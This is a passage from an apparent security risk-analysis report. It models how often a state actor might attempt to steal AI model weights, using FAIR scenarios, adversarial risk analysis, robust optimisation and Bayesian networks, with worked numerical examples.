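An analyst can instead build a separate scenario for each condition that affects several factors at once, such as high or low priority, and weight the results by how likely each condition is. This keeps the whole FAIR tree. It also follows The Open Group's advice to separate attackers who differ in capability or frequency, and extends that advice to a single attacker whose intentions are unknown. In the example, the developer would report 0.3 thefts a year if the state considers its model a high priority and 0.005 if it doesn't. Those two figures are more useful than the average of 0.153, because the government may be able to tell the developer which applies.

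Conditions can also describe what has already happened, for instance with one scenario for a state's first campaign and another for its return after a failure. To deal with feedback, the analyst has to estimate TEF again for each set of controls, considering what the state would do next. Two priorities, three campaigns and three sets of controls make 18 combinations to estimate, with little evidence for any of them.

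### Modelling the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis turns the frequency of attack into a result of the calculation. In *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity*, a 2014 study of offshore rigs, the defender assumes that the attacker picks whatever maximises his expected utility, meaning his average gain by his own values and beliefs. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies the approach to a sequence in which the defender installs controls, the attacker observes them and decides, and the defender then recovers from any successful attack. The calculation has four steps:

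1. For each option the attacker has, estimate a range for its value to him and for the chance of success he expects.
2. Draw one value from each range and work out which option he would choose.
3. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which he chooses an option is the probability of that attack.
4. Do the same for every possible set of controls, and choose the set that leaves the defender best off.

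A simplified example shows how this changes a FAIR estimate of weight theft. Suppose a state decides once a year whether to start a campaign. The campaign costs $10 million, and the expected punishment is $20 million. The developer doesn't know what a copy is worth to the state, so it draws the value from a uniform distribution between $100 million and $1 billion. The state acts if the chance of success times the value exceeds the combined $30 million.

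| Chance of success after new controls | Probability that the state acts | Thefts per year | Thefts per year if TEF stayed at 1 | Thefts per year if another route offers 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.078 | 0.10 | 0.078 |
| 5% | 44% | 0.022 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| 3% | 0% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.056 |

If the state has only one route, keeping threat event frequency (TEF) at 1 understates the effect of the controls, because they also deter attempts. If a second route offers an 8% chance of success, the state switches to it once its chance on the first falls below 8%, and spending more to defend the first route does not reduce the risk further.

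This repair keeps FAIR's loss magnitude and an estimate of vulnerability for each route, but replaces contact frequency and probability of action with the attacker's choice. The two methods fit together well because FAIR already names the three drivers of that choice. The model is weakest on the attacker's side. A government may act because its agencies are rivals or because an official gave an order, and the developer's range for what a copy is worth is a guess. The objection that analysts can't know what only the attacker knows also applies, since a wider range can't include a route the developer has never thought of.

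For such cases, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what is known and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. In their example, the light defence against both plans never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths, while the heavy defence against B can lead to 342,000. The light defence adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker cannot do research. A developer that followed this rule would spread its security budget over several routes to the weights, even if it thought attackers were most likely to use one of them.

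### Linking the factors in a Bayesian network

The Bayesian-network version of FAIR by Wang, Neil and Fenton keeps FAIR's factors but lets them depend on each other. In a network for the unknown-priority example, the state's priority would influence both TEF and vulnerability, which gives the correct 0.153. A network also updates every factor given new evidence. If the developer notices every campaign and sees at least one in a year, the probability that it is a high priority for the state rises from 50% to 83%, and the expected vulnerability to the next campaign rises from 27.5% to 42%. With such a network, the analyst still has to judge how a state would react to a new control. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) combines a Bayesian network with adversarial risk analysis, which derives the attacker's reaction from a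 model of the attacker's decision.
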